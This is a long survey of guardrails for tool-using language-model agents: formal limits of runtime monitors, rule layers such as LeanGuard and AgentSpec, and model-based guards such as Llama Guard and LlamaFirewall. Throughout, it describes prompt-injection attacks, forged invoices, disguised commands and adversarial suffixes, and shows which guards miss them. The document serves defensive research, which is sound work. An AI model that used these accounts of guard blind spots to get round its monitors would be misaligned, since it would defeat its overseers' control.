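# Guardrails for language-model agents: how safety filters are layered, tested and redesigned from measured failures

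## Theory: which policies a runtime check can enforce

Guardrails are checks that run around a language-model agent while it works. They can stop or change what the agent reads, says or does, or pass the decision to a person. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. The actions that matter most are its tool calls, which are structured requests to run something outside the model. For example, an agent that handles a company's invoices reads them from a mailbox, pays suppliers and writes to them. A guardrail might block a payment to an unknown account, or hold it until a manager approves. Some guardrails follow fixed rules, and others are themselves language models.

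Computer security researchers developed a theory of programs that police other programs long before language models existed. In this theory, a run is the sequence of actions a program takes, and a policy divides runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A guardrail can enforce some policies for the invoice agent, but no amount of engineering would let it enforce others.

### Monitors that watch and halt

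*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) worked out the limits of a monitor that can only watch each step of a program and halt the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor has no information about what the program would do later or would have done in other circumstances. It must therefore assess each run by itself and reject a bad run at some finite point. The policies that meet these restrictions are safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. Formally, if a run x breaks the policy P, there is some step n such that no continuation of the first n steps of x satisfies P.

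"Never pay one supplier more than £10,000 in a day" is a safety property. The monitor can enforce it by keeping a running total for each supplier and halting the agent before a payment that would exceed the limit. "The agent eventually sends the supplier a confirmation of every payment" is not a safety property, because the agent might still send a missing confirmation later. There is no step at which the rule has definitely been broken, and halting the agent would prevent it from sending the confirmation.

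Schneider pointed out that monitors cannot enforce some safety properties, so the common summary "monitors enforce exactly the safety properties" is slightly too strong. For example, a rule that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. "Pay every invoice within thirty days" is unenforceable for the same reason. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) defines the enforceable class precisely for monitors that can stop every action they observe. These monitors enforce exactly the safety properties that the empty run satisfies and for which an algorithm can decide whether any given finite run complies.

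Some policies cannot be checked by examining a single run. Suppose an agent may tell suppliers when to expect payment, and the date may depend on the invoice's terms but not on a confidential plan to drop the supplier. An email promising payment on the 28th leaks the plan only if the agent would have promised a different date without the plan, and checking this requires comparing two runs. Schneider had already noted that restrictions on information flow are not properties of single runs. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) apply this to agents in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. They prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects none of these violations. Any run taken alone complies because it agrees with itself, so such a monitor cannot flag any run.

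A single-run monitor can enforce a stricter policy, such as a ban on all outgoing email once the agent has opened the confidential file, but this causes false alarms. Taint tracking, which labels sensitive data and follows the labels, is less restrictive. It catches labelled text on its way into an email, but has no label to follow when the secret only influences the choice of a date. Pandey and colleagues also asked nine language models to judge proposed actions in a constructed case. The models almost always approved the action when they judged one action at a time, but flagged it when they saw the two runs together. None of the six guardrails in their survey compares runs.

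### Monitors that hold actions back

Many real guardrails can delay or rewrite actions as well as halt the program. Ligatti and colleagues model these abilities with the edit automaton, a monitor that can suppress an action the program attempts and insert actions on the program's behalf. The automaton can withhold actions while reporting success to the program, then release them once they form an acceptable sequence. To enforce the confirmation policy, it holds each payment until the agent issues the confirmation and then executes both, so no payment goes through without confirmation.

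This adds the policies that Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, for which an infinite run is acceptable if and only if infinitely many of its finite openings are acceptable. A run may break the policy for a while, but it must always return to compliance. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so is any policy built from complete transactions. Policies with overlapping obligations can fall outside the class. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and the agent always starts the next payment before confirming the last. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but some payment is always outstanding, so this policy is not a renewal property.

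A more serious limit is that the monitor must be able to simulate the action convincingly. It cannot simulate sending an email when the agent's next step depends on the reply. Likewise, if the supplier confirms only after receiving payment, an automaton that holds the payment until confirmation will never release it.

### Agents and the older theory

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, lists four ways in which tool-using agents make this theory harder to apply. The predicates in a policy may be fallible, since a judge (a language model asked for a verdict) has to decide whether an email contains personal data, for example, and can get it wrong. Effects may be irreversible, as with a bank transfer. Actions carry unbounded data, since a payment can name any account and any amount. Untrusted content can also steer what the agent proposes, for example through instructions planted in an invoice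 (prompt injection). Ray does not claim a theorem that covers all four at once, and each result has its own assumptions.

The simplest result assumes that every factual question in the policy is answered correctly. A gate decides on each action before it takes effect. Ray requires the gate to be sound, meaning that nothing it lets through breaks the policy, whatever the agent proposes, and transparent, meaning that it never blocks or alters an action in a compliant run. Let Good(P) be the set of finite runs that have not yet broken a policy P. Provided some run satisfies P, a gate can enforce P if and only if P is a safety property and the gate's memory suffices to recognise Good(P). The memory consists of a finite set of states, registers for data such as account numbers, and counters, including one per supplier.

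An edit automaton loses its extra enforcement power when actions cannot be undone. For example, the run "pay, confirm" complies with the policy, so a transparent gate must let the payment through, but it cannot recall the money if no confirmation follows. Letting the gate substitute a safe action for an unsafe one does not enlarge the class of enforceable policies, though it may waste less of the agent's work than simply blocking the action.

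Ray also asks whether a designer can check a set of rules before using it, starting with whether the rules can ever fire. If the rule language has two counters that rules can decrease and test for zero, no algorithm can answer this for every set of rules, because such rules can simulate any computer program. If counters only grow, and rules compare them only with fixed numbers, an algorithm exists (the problem is in PSPACE, meaning it can be solved with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the rules). Once a total has passed its cap, the exact figure no longer matters, which leaves finitely many cases to search. Spending caps, quotas and "send nothing after the user revokes access" all fit this restricted language, which seems a good reason to keep payment rules simple.

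### What "certified" covers

When a policy depends on a fallible judge, the gate has to trade missed violations against false alarms. Let β be the miss rate, the share of violations that the gate lets through, and let roc(β) be the lowest false alarm rate (the share of compliant actions blocked) that any decision rule can reach at that miss rate with the given information. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, no ensemble or wrapper that uses the same information can get below roc(β). New information can help if the judge uses it. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls, where the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other, unauthorised call came from a tool's output. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher risk score in 116 pairs, one with 3 billion did so in 15, and one with 0.5 billion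 did so in none.

Small miss rates add up over a task. If each of H steps is a violation and the check misses each one independently with probability β, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − β)ᴴ. For a 5% miss rate and 20 steps, that chance is 64%.

To keep the expected share of unsafe episodes at or below δ, Ray's certificate uses a sample of known violations to set the judge's threshold so that the expected miss rate per step is at most δ/H. This requires no assumptions about the shape of the score distribution or independence between steps, but it does require exchangeability, meaning that the sampled violations and those met in deployment are statistically interchangeable. The guarantee is an average over episodes and possible calibration samples, and a gate that blocks everything satisfies it.

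The gate may well block every action if few violations are available for calibration. With n sampled violations, the threshold is the score whose rank from the bottom is (n + 1)δ/H, rounded down, and if that rank is zero the gate blocks everything. Avoiding this at δ = 5% and H = 20 steps requires at least 399 known violations. Ray tried single-step calibration on instructions from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions, which supplied only 35 violations to divide between calibration and testing. At δ = 5%, all 23 judges blocked everything. At δ = 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of the harmless requests.

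"Certified" in Ray's sense means either exact enforcement given correct answers to the policy's factual questions, or an average bound on risk under stated statistical assumptions. It does not mean that everything the gate allows is safe. If an attacker can alter the judge's input and raise its miss rate by up to η per step, the bound over H steps grows from δ to δ + Hη. One fixed 16-token addition raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. With a 20-point increase, the bound reaches at least 100% in five steps and so guarantees nothing. The daily spending cap is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the judge.

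### Error curves once the gate is in place

Blocking an action changes what the agent does next, so a judge's measured performance on logs of the agent running without a gate may not hold once the gate is in place. This affects the natural way to choose a judge, which is to score it on those logs and pick a point on the resulting curve.

Ray proves this with a two-step example, adapted here to invoices. Two agents each propose a payment that is fraudulent half the time. If the payment goes through, both finish with a harmless action. If it is blocked, agent A moves on to a harmless action, while agent B proposes another payment that is also fraudulent half the time. The judge gives every action the same score, so it cannot help a gate separate fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. A gate that must let no fraud through therefore has to block the first payment from either agent, which blocks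 half a legitimate payment on average. It can then stop blocking A, but it has to block B's second payment too, which doubles that average. The logs recorded without the gate and the judge's scores are identical for A and B, so the designer cannot tell from them which agent is in use.

Ray reran a small agent on AgentDojo, with 949 episodes per condition. A gate using the 3-billion-parameter judge cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% by blocking 78% of all calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lighter gate with the 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 12% of calls and had no significant effect across the benchmark. Ray also compared 389 matched episodes with and without each gate. The 3-billion gate stopped 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with it. The 7-billion gate stopped 29, but 22 others succeeded only with it.

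Ray may be a little too quick to treat the attacks that appeared only with a gate as proof of feedback. The ungated agent's results also varied between runs, with 45 successful attacks on these episodes in one run and 38 in another, so some of the attacks that appeared only with a gate could be noise. Comparing two ungated runs episode by episode would show how many. The theoretical point does not depend on that number.

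### Limits on filtering text

Many guardrails inspect text instead of actions, and the impossibility results for these are stronger. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a model that can produce any finite string. They prove that a program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids. No such algorithm exists for a policy such as "no script that would make an unauthorised payment when run", and any program that blocks all the forbidden scripts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

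However, the theorem is about the number of strings that produce errors, and even infinitely many errors may all be on strings that nobody will ever produce. Amer and colleagues stress that it sets no minimum on the average error rate. The theorem also doesn't rule out a monitor that checks each action of the script as it runs. Such a monitor only has to recognise an unauthorised payment when the script attempts it, which it can do exactly.

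Even where an exact filter exists in principle, it may take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for some models, no prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The result assumes that the filter has no access to the model's weights when deployed and must accept ordinary prompts, of which there are many. It also assumes that there are cryptographic puzzles nobody can solve in less than a set amount of computing time. In a companion theorem about filtering outputs, even a filter with more computing power than the model fails.

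This describes deployed filters only in part. The speed assumption fits most of them, since a filter that takes as much computation as the model is hard to justify. The assumption that the filter has no access to the weights fits a company that puts its own filter around someone else's model, but not a developer who can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The assumption about the model itself fits least well. The theorem shows that some models defeat every such filter, but Ball and colleagues grant that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. They answer that contrived weaknesses in cryptography tend to become real ones, which is a fair warning but doesn't establish that any model in use is of this kind. The output theorem matters only where harm is hard to recognise, as in a long business plan that quietly disfavours some customers,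 and not where it is easy to recognise, as in a payment to an account missing from the supplier list.

Their broader claim, that external filters cannot deliver safety, goes further than the theorems do. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't determine the miss rate of a particular filter on a particular model, which has to be measured.

### What to measure

Amer and colleagues recommend writing any policy that depends on meaning or effect as a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. Ray puts this target in a usable form, such as a miss rate of at most 5% with at most 10% false alarms. The area under the error curve, the usual summary figure, cannot replace such a target. Three of Ray's judges had nearly the same area, about 0.81, but their curves differed visibly at the low false alarm rates where a gate would have to operate.

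An evaluation then has to include paired runs with and without the gate, record whether the agent is told about blocks, and count both finished tasks and the attacks that appear only when the gate is on. Anyone who offers a certificate should report how many violations were used for calibration and where they came from, whether the resulting gate blocks everything, and how much the miss rate rises under a named attack. Schneider showed that several exact monitors in a row enforce all their policies together. With fallible judges, however, the gain from adding another guardrail, or layer, depends on whether the layers miss the same cases.

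Rules that can be enforced without a judge need a different test. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file, which holds only if the monitor's definition of "send" covers every way of sending, including obscure ones. For the invoice agent, the test is whether every way money can leave the company passes through the gate.

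## Controlled tests of rules and formal policies on tool calls

Suppose the invoice agent reads an invoice and proposes a tool call that would pay £4,000 into the account printed on it. Company policy allows payments only to accounts on the supplier list, caps each supplier at £10,000 a day, and requires a manager to confirm any payment above £3,000. A rule layer, which decides using fixed code or patterns and no model, can enforce all three rules if it has the necessary facts when the call arrives. AgentTrust, AgentSpec and LeanGuard are designs for such a layer, and they differ mainly in which facts a rule can use.

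### Patterns in the text of an action

The simplest rules search for dangerous text. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) has 170 such rules for shell commands, cloud services, databases and credentials. Before an action runs, AgentTrust records its type, the tool and the raw text of the command or request. It undoes common disguises in shell commands without running them, and checks each resulting version. Each rule specifies the action types it covers, a text pattern, a risk level and a verdict. If several rules match, the most severe verdict applies. If none match, the action is allowed by default, though an operator can change the default to human review. Internal errors always lead to review.

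Yang's rules would probably let the £4,000 payment through, because they target software operations. The company could add a pattern for calls to the payment tool, but a pattern applies only to the text of a single call, which contains neither the supplier list nor the day's earlier payments. AgentTrust also has a tracker for seven dangerous sequences, such as reading a secret, encoding it and sending it out, but the tracker recognises each step by its type and text and cannot add up amounts. Yang's tests contain only single actions, so they could not measure what the tracker contributes.

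The rules alone gave the right verdict on 95.0% of 300 test actions. They missed 5.4% of the actions that should have been blocked, compared with 88.4% for a plain list of 50 patterns, and raised false alarms on 2.3% of the harmless ones. Their median delay was under two milliseconds. Yang developed the rules using the same 300 actions, so the results show how well rules can fit known cases but are weak evidence of how well they handle new ones.

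### Triggers and conditions

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give rules access to more than text. AgentSpec is a small language in which each rule names a trigger, the conditions to check and what to do if they hold. Adapted from their example of a money transfer, a rule for the invoice agent might read:

```
rule @inspect_payment
trigger Payment
check !is_listed_supplier
enforce user_inspection
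end
```

The software pauses the agent just before it makes a payment and runs the function `is_listed_supplier`. The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule applies if the account is missing from the list. The user then has to approve or stop the payment. Rules can also stop the agent entirely, run a prepared action, or prompt the agent's own model to reconsider, although the last option makes the decision depend on a fallible model again.

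Conditions are ordinary functions that receive the user's request and the run so far. One function could look up the supplier and another could add up the day's payments. The second should use the company's ledger, because the record of one run would omit payments made in other runs. If the £4,000 payment goes to a listed supplier, the rule above does not apply and the payment proceeds without involving the manager. AgentSpec intervenes only where a rule applies, so the author has to think of the confirmation rule as well.

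Wang and colleagues first tested rules they had written by hand. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run a program in 422 cases. Their 25 rules flagged 333 of these programs. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs as a user would and let 58 run because they were harmless. In a second test, on an agent that controls a household robot, 12 rules cut the completion rate for hazardous tasks to zero in every hazard category, from a high of 79% in one category. Success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. As with AgentTrust, the rules had an advantage in these tests because Wang and colleagues wrote them from the risk descriptions in the test data.

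### Policies in a proof language

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, write policies in Lean 4, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs about its own programs. When the invoice agent proposes the payment, the surrounding software intercepts the call and treats everything in it as untrusted. An adapter takes a snapshot of the company's records and derives the facts the policy needs, such as who owns the account and how much the supplier has already received. Text inside an email or invoice never counts as evidence, so a planted sentence claiming the manager has approved the payment has no effect.

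State predicates are conditions on these facts. The policy can also refer to earlier events through three past-time operators:

- PREVIOUS means that a condition held at the preceding relevant event.
- ONCE means that a matching event happened at some earlier time.
- SINCE means that a condition has held continuously since some earlier event.

The author can limit each operator to a time window, or to events about the same person, conversation or resource. "The agent has read this invoice" uses ONCE, limited to events about that invoice. "Nobody has revoked the agent's authority since the manager granted it" uses SINCE. All three operators refer only to past events, so the language cannot require the eventual confirmation email.

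A policy combines three kinds of rule. A permit authorises a class of actions, a requirement adds a condition that must hold, and a forbid blocks an action outright. LeanGuard allows a call if and only if

(some applicable permit holds) ∧ (every applicable requirement holds) ∧ (no applicable forbid holds) ∧ (the evaluation produced no error).

The last condition matters most when records are missing. Suppose the policy requires that the account not be on a fraud list, and the list fails to load. A poorly written program might search an empty list, find no match and approve the payment, whereas LeanGuard denies the call.

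For the £4,000 payment, the company would write a permit for payments, plus requirements covering the supplier list, the daily cap and the manager's confirmation. The confirmation covers one exact account and amount, and the agent can use it only once. If every condition holds, LeanGuard records the payment as dispatched before the bank receives it, so a slow reply from the bank cannot cause the agent to pay twice.

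### What the proof covers

Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of their policy language in temporal logic, separately from the code that evaluates policies. They proved that the code and the definition agree for every policy and every history, so any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy as the logic defines it. Lean checks the proof when it builds the policy, so individual calls need no further proof.

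This rules out bugs in the evaluator, but not mistakes in the policy. If the policy's author types a daily cap of £100,000 instead of £10,000, LeanGuard will enforce the wrong cap. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents another executable rule system, warns that a missing exception also produces wrong decisions. Among other checks, it recommends mutation tests, in which the author deliberately breaks a rule to see whether any test fails.

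The guarantee also assumes that the adapter reports the records accurately and that every consequential call passes through LeanGuard. It does not cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent. In the experiments, a language model acted as the confirmation screen and sometimes made mistakes in this step. For example, one approval did not preserve the customer's limit on what they would pay.

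### LeanGuard's results

The main test used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company under a written policy. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks. Without a guardrail, they executed at least 33 record-changing calls that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of the 1,390 episodes. The true number may be higher because Sankar and colleagues could not check customers' consent after the fact. With LeanGuard, the agents executed no forbidden calls.

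That zero is guaranteed, because the same policy determines which calls may run and which count as violations. The effect on ordinary tasks is more informative. Task success was 72.7% without LeanGuard and 68.9% when the agent was told only that a denied call had not run, a statistically significant drop. When the agent was also told which rule the call broke and given a hint, success was 70.9%, not significantly different from the unguarded rate.

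Sankar and colleagues also asked a judge to look for breaches of the full written policy, including the parts they had not translated into Lean. It flagged 9.7% of unguarded episodes and 6.5% of episodes with LeanGuard and explanatory denials. Some of the 88 flagged episodes in the LeanGuard group were the judge's mistakes. For instance, it flagged 18 activations of phone roaming without access to the record showing that the customer's line was abroad. Others exposed real gaps in the Lean policy, such as not preventing customers from being passed to human staff too early.

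Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on parts of DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct prompt injection, where the attack arrives in the request itself, from 57.9% to 5.9%. It cut the success rate of indirect attacks, which arrive in content the agent reads, from 22.3% to 3.8%. These rates exclude about 14% of the guarded episodes, mostly because a conversation grew too long or the benchmark's judge failed.

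The deployment was also read-only. Because the agent could not change any record, success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, and to zero in finance, travel and legal work. These settings would prevent an invoice agent from paying a fraudster, but only by preventing all payments. The telecom results are better evidence, since ordinary telecom tasks rarely need to change records. In telecom, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%.

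LeanGuard allowed no tool call that changed anything in any of the 289 attack episodes that still succeeded. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a misreported bill or a request for card details under a false pretext. A gate on tool calls can stop this only if sending the text is itself a tool call and the gate can assess the content.

### How much of a policy code can enforce

A rule layer needs requirements that a program can check. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents and found that few supply such requirements. Forty-nine give the agent no safety requirements, and 19 give only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only seven state requirements concrete enough to verify from the agent's actions, and the remaining five were unclear. Most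 existing benchmarks cannot show what a rule layer would achieve because they contain no rules to enforce.

Their second study examined the requirements of three benchmarks one by one. It used τ²-Bench's airline policy and CAR-bench's policy for an in-car voice assistant. MedAgentBench, which tests a medical-records assistant, had no policy, so the researchers had language models generate one. They judged that code could enforce 42 of 51 requirements in τ²-Bench, 17 of 18 in CAR-bench and 34 of 57 in MedAgentBench, or 93 of 126 (74%) overall. All but five of the 93 need only simple mechanisms, such as checking a call's arguments, requiring confirmation through fixed code or replacing the agent's message with a template.

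The requirements that code cannot enforce concern tone, invented information, the order of a conversation and common sense. For example, the airline agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and someone has to interpret what counts as asking. Code could enforce a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but this would turn away customers who ask for their money back in other words.

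Code can check some rules only after the tool is changed. The airline's cancellation tool takes a ticket number, which does not identify the person asking. Hong and colleagues added a user identifier to the call, so that code can compare it with the ticket's owner and reject a mismatch. But the agent fills in the identifier and might copy the owner's from the ticket record. Taking the identifier from the customer's login would prevent this, and LeanGuard similarly checks ownership against the authenticated customer. The invoice agent's payment tool could likewise require an invoice number, so that code could compare the account and amount with the invoice on file.

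*PolicyGuard* (2026) divides the same airline policy into 43 requirements and finds that a guardrail with access only to a call's arguments cannot check 29 of them, because they depend on the dialogue or on an earlier lookup. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' seemingly opposite conclusion, since the checks they have in mind may consult the airline's database. The difference between the two counts shows how much more a rule layer can check when it has access to the records.

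### What enforcement does to task success

In their third study, Hong and colleagues ran the benchmarks with and without guardrails that implemented the enforceable rules in code. The agent's prompt included the full written policy in both conditions. The table shows the share of runs without guardrails that broke an enforceable rule, and the task success rates.

| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, no guardrails | Task success, no guardrails | Task success, with guardrails |
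|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The gains are statistically significant on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench but not on τ²-Bench. The MedAgentBench result also depends on which tools the unguarded agent used. With the benchmark's original general-purpose tools, it succeeded 64% of the time, which is not significantly below the guarded agent's 67%. The violation rates may be a little high, because a run counted as unsafe if the agent could not supply an extra argument that a check needed. Enforcement seems to have done no visible harm to task success and to have sometimes improved it.

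*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) offers an explanation for the gains. The airline tools in τ²-bench carry out any well-formed request, even one that the policy forbids. An agent that cancels the wrong booking gets no error message and carries on, but the task has already failed. Reddy and colleagues added four hand-written checks that run before the agent changes any record. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a separate set of runs showed almost the same gain. Of the 31 extra successes in the first set, 25 came on tasks where a check had blocked an action. The success rate of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

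The same checks helped little in the retail tasks, where the tools already refuse most forbidden requests. This may partly explain why LeanGuard with explanatory denials raised success by 2.4 points on the airline tasks but lowered it by 7.9 points in retail. Another possible reason is that LeanGuard's retail policy was stricter than the benchmark's. It let the agent modify each order only once, and this rule was a factor in 158 stopped calls.

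### Are rules brittle?

Disguising an action can hide it from rules that match text patterns. When Yang switched off the step that undoes disguises, AgentTrust's miss rate on a further 630 actions rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. Both rates are probably too low, because Yang had added rules for actions in this set that the earlier rules missed. Better patterns would not solve every case, because an upload command may send a public file or a secret one, and the text does not always show which.

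Checking the account number against the supplier list avoids this problem, because rewording the invoice does not change the account. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested a similar rule on the banking tasks of AgentDojo. Their agent could pay only accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history. The rule cut attack success from 46.5% to zero, although in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent diverted the payment to another account in the history, which the rule allows.

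With the rule in place, success on legitimate tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, a difference that could be chance on 16 tasks. The rule clearly caused one refusal, when the user asked the agent to pay a bill and the account number appeared only in the bill. The invoice agent would have the same problem with every new supplier, so the company needs a separate way to add suppliers to the list, which the agent should not be able to use.

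Rules can also crash. When one does, Reddy and colleagues let the call proceed to avoid blocking legitimate work, AgentTrust sends it to a human, and LeanGuard denies it. On τ²-bench, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them because of software faults rather than the policy. Denial still seems the better choice for bank transfers, which are hard to reverse.

### Are rules costly to write?

The rule sets in these experiments are short. LeanGuard's three τ²-bench policies cover 43 tools with 45 rules, written in 583 lines of Lean. In AgentSpec's household tests, a single rule about pouring liquids covered 96 of the 250 hazardous tasks. Making sure the rules are right is harder. Of the four checks that Reddy and colleagues wrote, one was correct all 161 times it blocked a call, and another was correct only 5% of the time.

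Language models can draft the rules, with mixed results. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model a tenth of their coding and household cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest. The rules caught 87% of the risky programs. For the household robot, 96% of what the rules stopped was hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the system files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as a ban on all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant.

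*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that a model turned the τ²-bench airline policy into 16 rules in one call, and that the rules gave the expected verdict on 32 of 33 hand-written tests. Yu and colleagues had more trouble with the same policy, finding structural defects in 37% of the candidate airline rules their model extracted, compared with 13% of the retail ones. For example, the instruction to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the tools needed to log in.

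Fixed code can find many such defects without another model by comparing each rule with the list of tools and the arguments they accept. After these checks repaired or rejected the defective rules, the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks.

A rule can pass all these checks and still be wrong, so Yu and colleagues also replayed their rules over recordings of the unguarded agent. In a domain they used for development, this revealed a rule that would have blocked 95.9% of one tool's calls in successful runs. The invoice company could likewise replay a new rule over last year's legitimate payments before letting it block anything.

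## Controlled tests of filters and judges that are themselves models

LeanGuard could not stop attacks whose harm was in what the agent wrote. A guardrail has to interpret language to recognise that an email misreports a bill, and in practice that takes another model. Such guards can make mistakes that fixed rules do not. Some read a single message, while others read the agent's whole run, including its tool calls and their results.

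### From single messages to whole runs

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for guards that read messages in *Llama Guard*. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 on examples with safety labels. The guard classifies the user's prompt and the assistant's reply as separate tasks, using six categories of harm such as violence, weapons and criminal planning. Developers can substitute other categories by changing the guard's prompt. *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks through Chain of Thought* (2024) reports that it matched or beat commercial moderation tools on two test sets. Later versions have 14 categories and return either "safe" or "unsafe" with the codes of the categories violated, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation.

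NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that NVIDIA released in 2023. The developer writes conversation flows in a small language called Colang and gives sample phrases for each user intent. A language model matches the user's message to one of these intents, and the toolkit follows the corresponding flow. The developer can add checks on inputs, retrieved documents, tool calls and outputs, using either fixed code or a model such as Llama Guard. NeMo Guardrails has no miss rate of its own, because that depends on the flows and checks the developer chooses.

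Checking only the messages between a user and an agent is often not enough to guard the agent. If a user asks the invoice agent to pay this week's bills and it replies that it has, both messages look harmless even if one payment went to a fraudster. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* notes that most guard models are nevertheless trained on an agent's inputs and outputs, not the steps between them.

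In *AgentDoG 1.5*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested message classifiers on whole agent runs from ATBench, a benchmark of 1,000 runs, 497 of them unsafe. Llama Guard 3 missed 96.2% of the unsafe runs, and the newer Llama Guard 4 missed 69.1%. NemoGuard, a safety classifier from NVIDIA, missed 58.4% and classified 49.9% of all runs correctly, about the same as chance. The test gives a reason not to use these models alone on agents, but it reveals little about how well they moderate chat, the job they were built for.

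### Comparing the agent's behaviour with the user's goal

Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, combined three guards in an open-source package that Meta uses in production:

- PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that reads text from users, web pages and documents, and labels it benign or malicious. Meta trained it on a large collection of known attacks.
- AlignmentCheck is a large general model, Llama 4 Maverick, with a prompt that includes a few worked examples. It compares the agent's reasoning, tool calls and output with the user's original request, and halts the agent if they diverge.
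- CodeShield searches code the agent has written for insecure patterns. It uses fixed rules, so it is a rule layer.

Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* illustrates the division of labour with a travel-planning agent that reads a review page containing planted instructions. PromptGuard 2 discards the page if the instructions resemble a known jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model past its safeguards. If they get through and the agent starts collecting the user's chat history to send elsewhere, AlignmentCheck should flag this because it does not help plan a trip.

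This design would leave the invoice agent vulnerable to forged invoices. An invoice with a fraudster's account number needs no jailbreak phrasing, and the user asked the agent to pay invoices, so neither PromptGuard 2 nor AlignmentCheck has an obvious basis for flagging it. A rule that checks the account number against the supplier list would stop the payment.

Meta tested PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck on private data sets, and *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports the results. PromptGuard 2 missed 2.5% of attacks with its threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate. AlignmentCheck missed 17% and raised false alarms on 2.5% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, with ten different models as the agent, LlamaFirewall cut the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.7%. In a separate test of code in seven languages, CodeShield missed 21% of the insecure patterns, and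 96% of what it flagged was insecure, according to a summary of the work by Chennabasappa and colleagues.

PromptGuard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Groq, which hosts the model, reports in *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* that the smaller version has 75% less delay than larger models. The smaller version misses 11.3% of attacks at the same 1% false alarm rate. AlignmentCheck is bound to be slower than either version because it calls a far larger model.

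A 1% false alarm rate per scan can also mean a higher rate per document. PromptGuard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning each. If a supplier's contract fills ten segments and false alarms on them are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%.

### Checking the run against a written policy

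AlignmentCheck compares the agent's behaviour only with the user's request. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) instead uses rules drawn from policy documents such as company handbooks and regulations. GPT-4o extracts policies from the documents and translates them into rules in temporal logic. It then splits vague rules into more specific ones and merges duplicates, and experts may correct the result. ShieldAgent groups the rules by the action they concern, so it needs to check only the relevant group when the agent acts.

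Each rule consists of true-or-false conditions, such as "the account is on the supplier list". ShieldAgent plans how to check each condition, then searches the run's history, asks a model a yes-or-no question or calls a moderation service. Software then uses exact logic to work out which rules the action would break, but the answers it starts from may be wrong.

LeanGuard denies a call that breaks any requirement, whereas ShieldAgent gives each rule r a learned weight θᵣ. Chen and colleagues chose weights because some extracted rules may be inaccurate, and enforcing them all strictly could cause many false alarms. Given the facts, ShieldAgent compares taking the action with not taking it, and assigns each option a probability proportional to

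exp(sum of θᵣ over the rules that the option satisfies).

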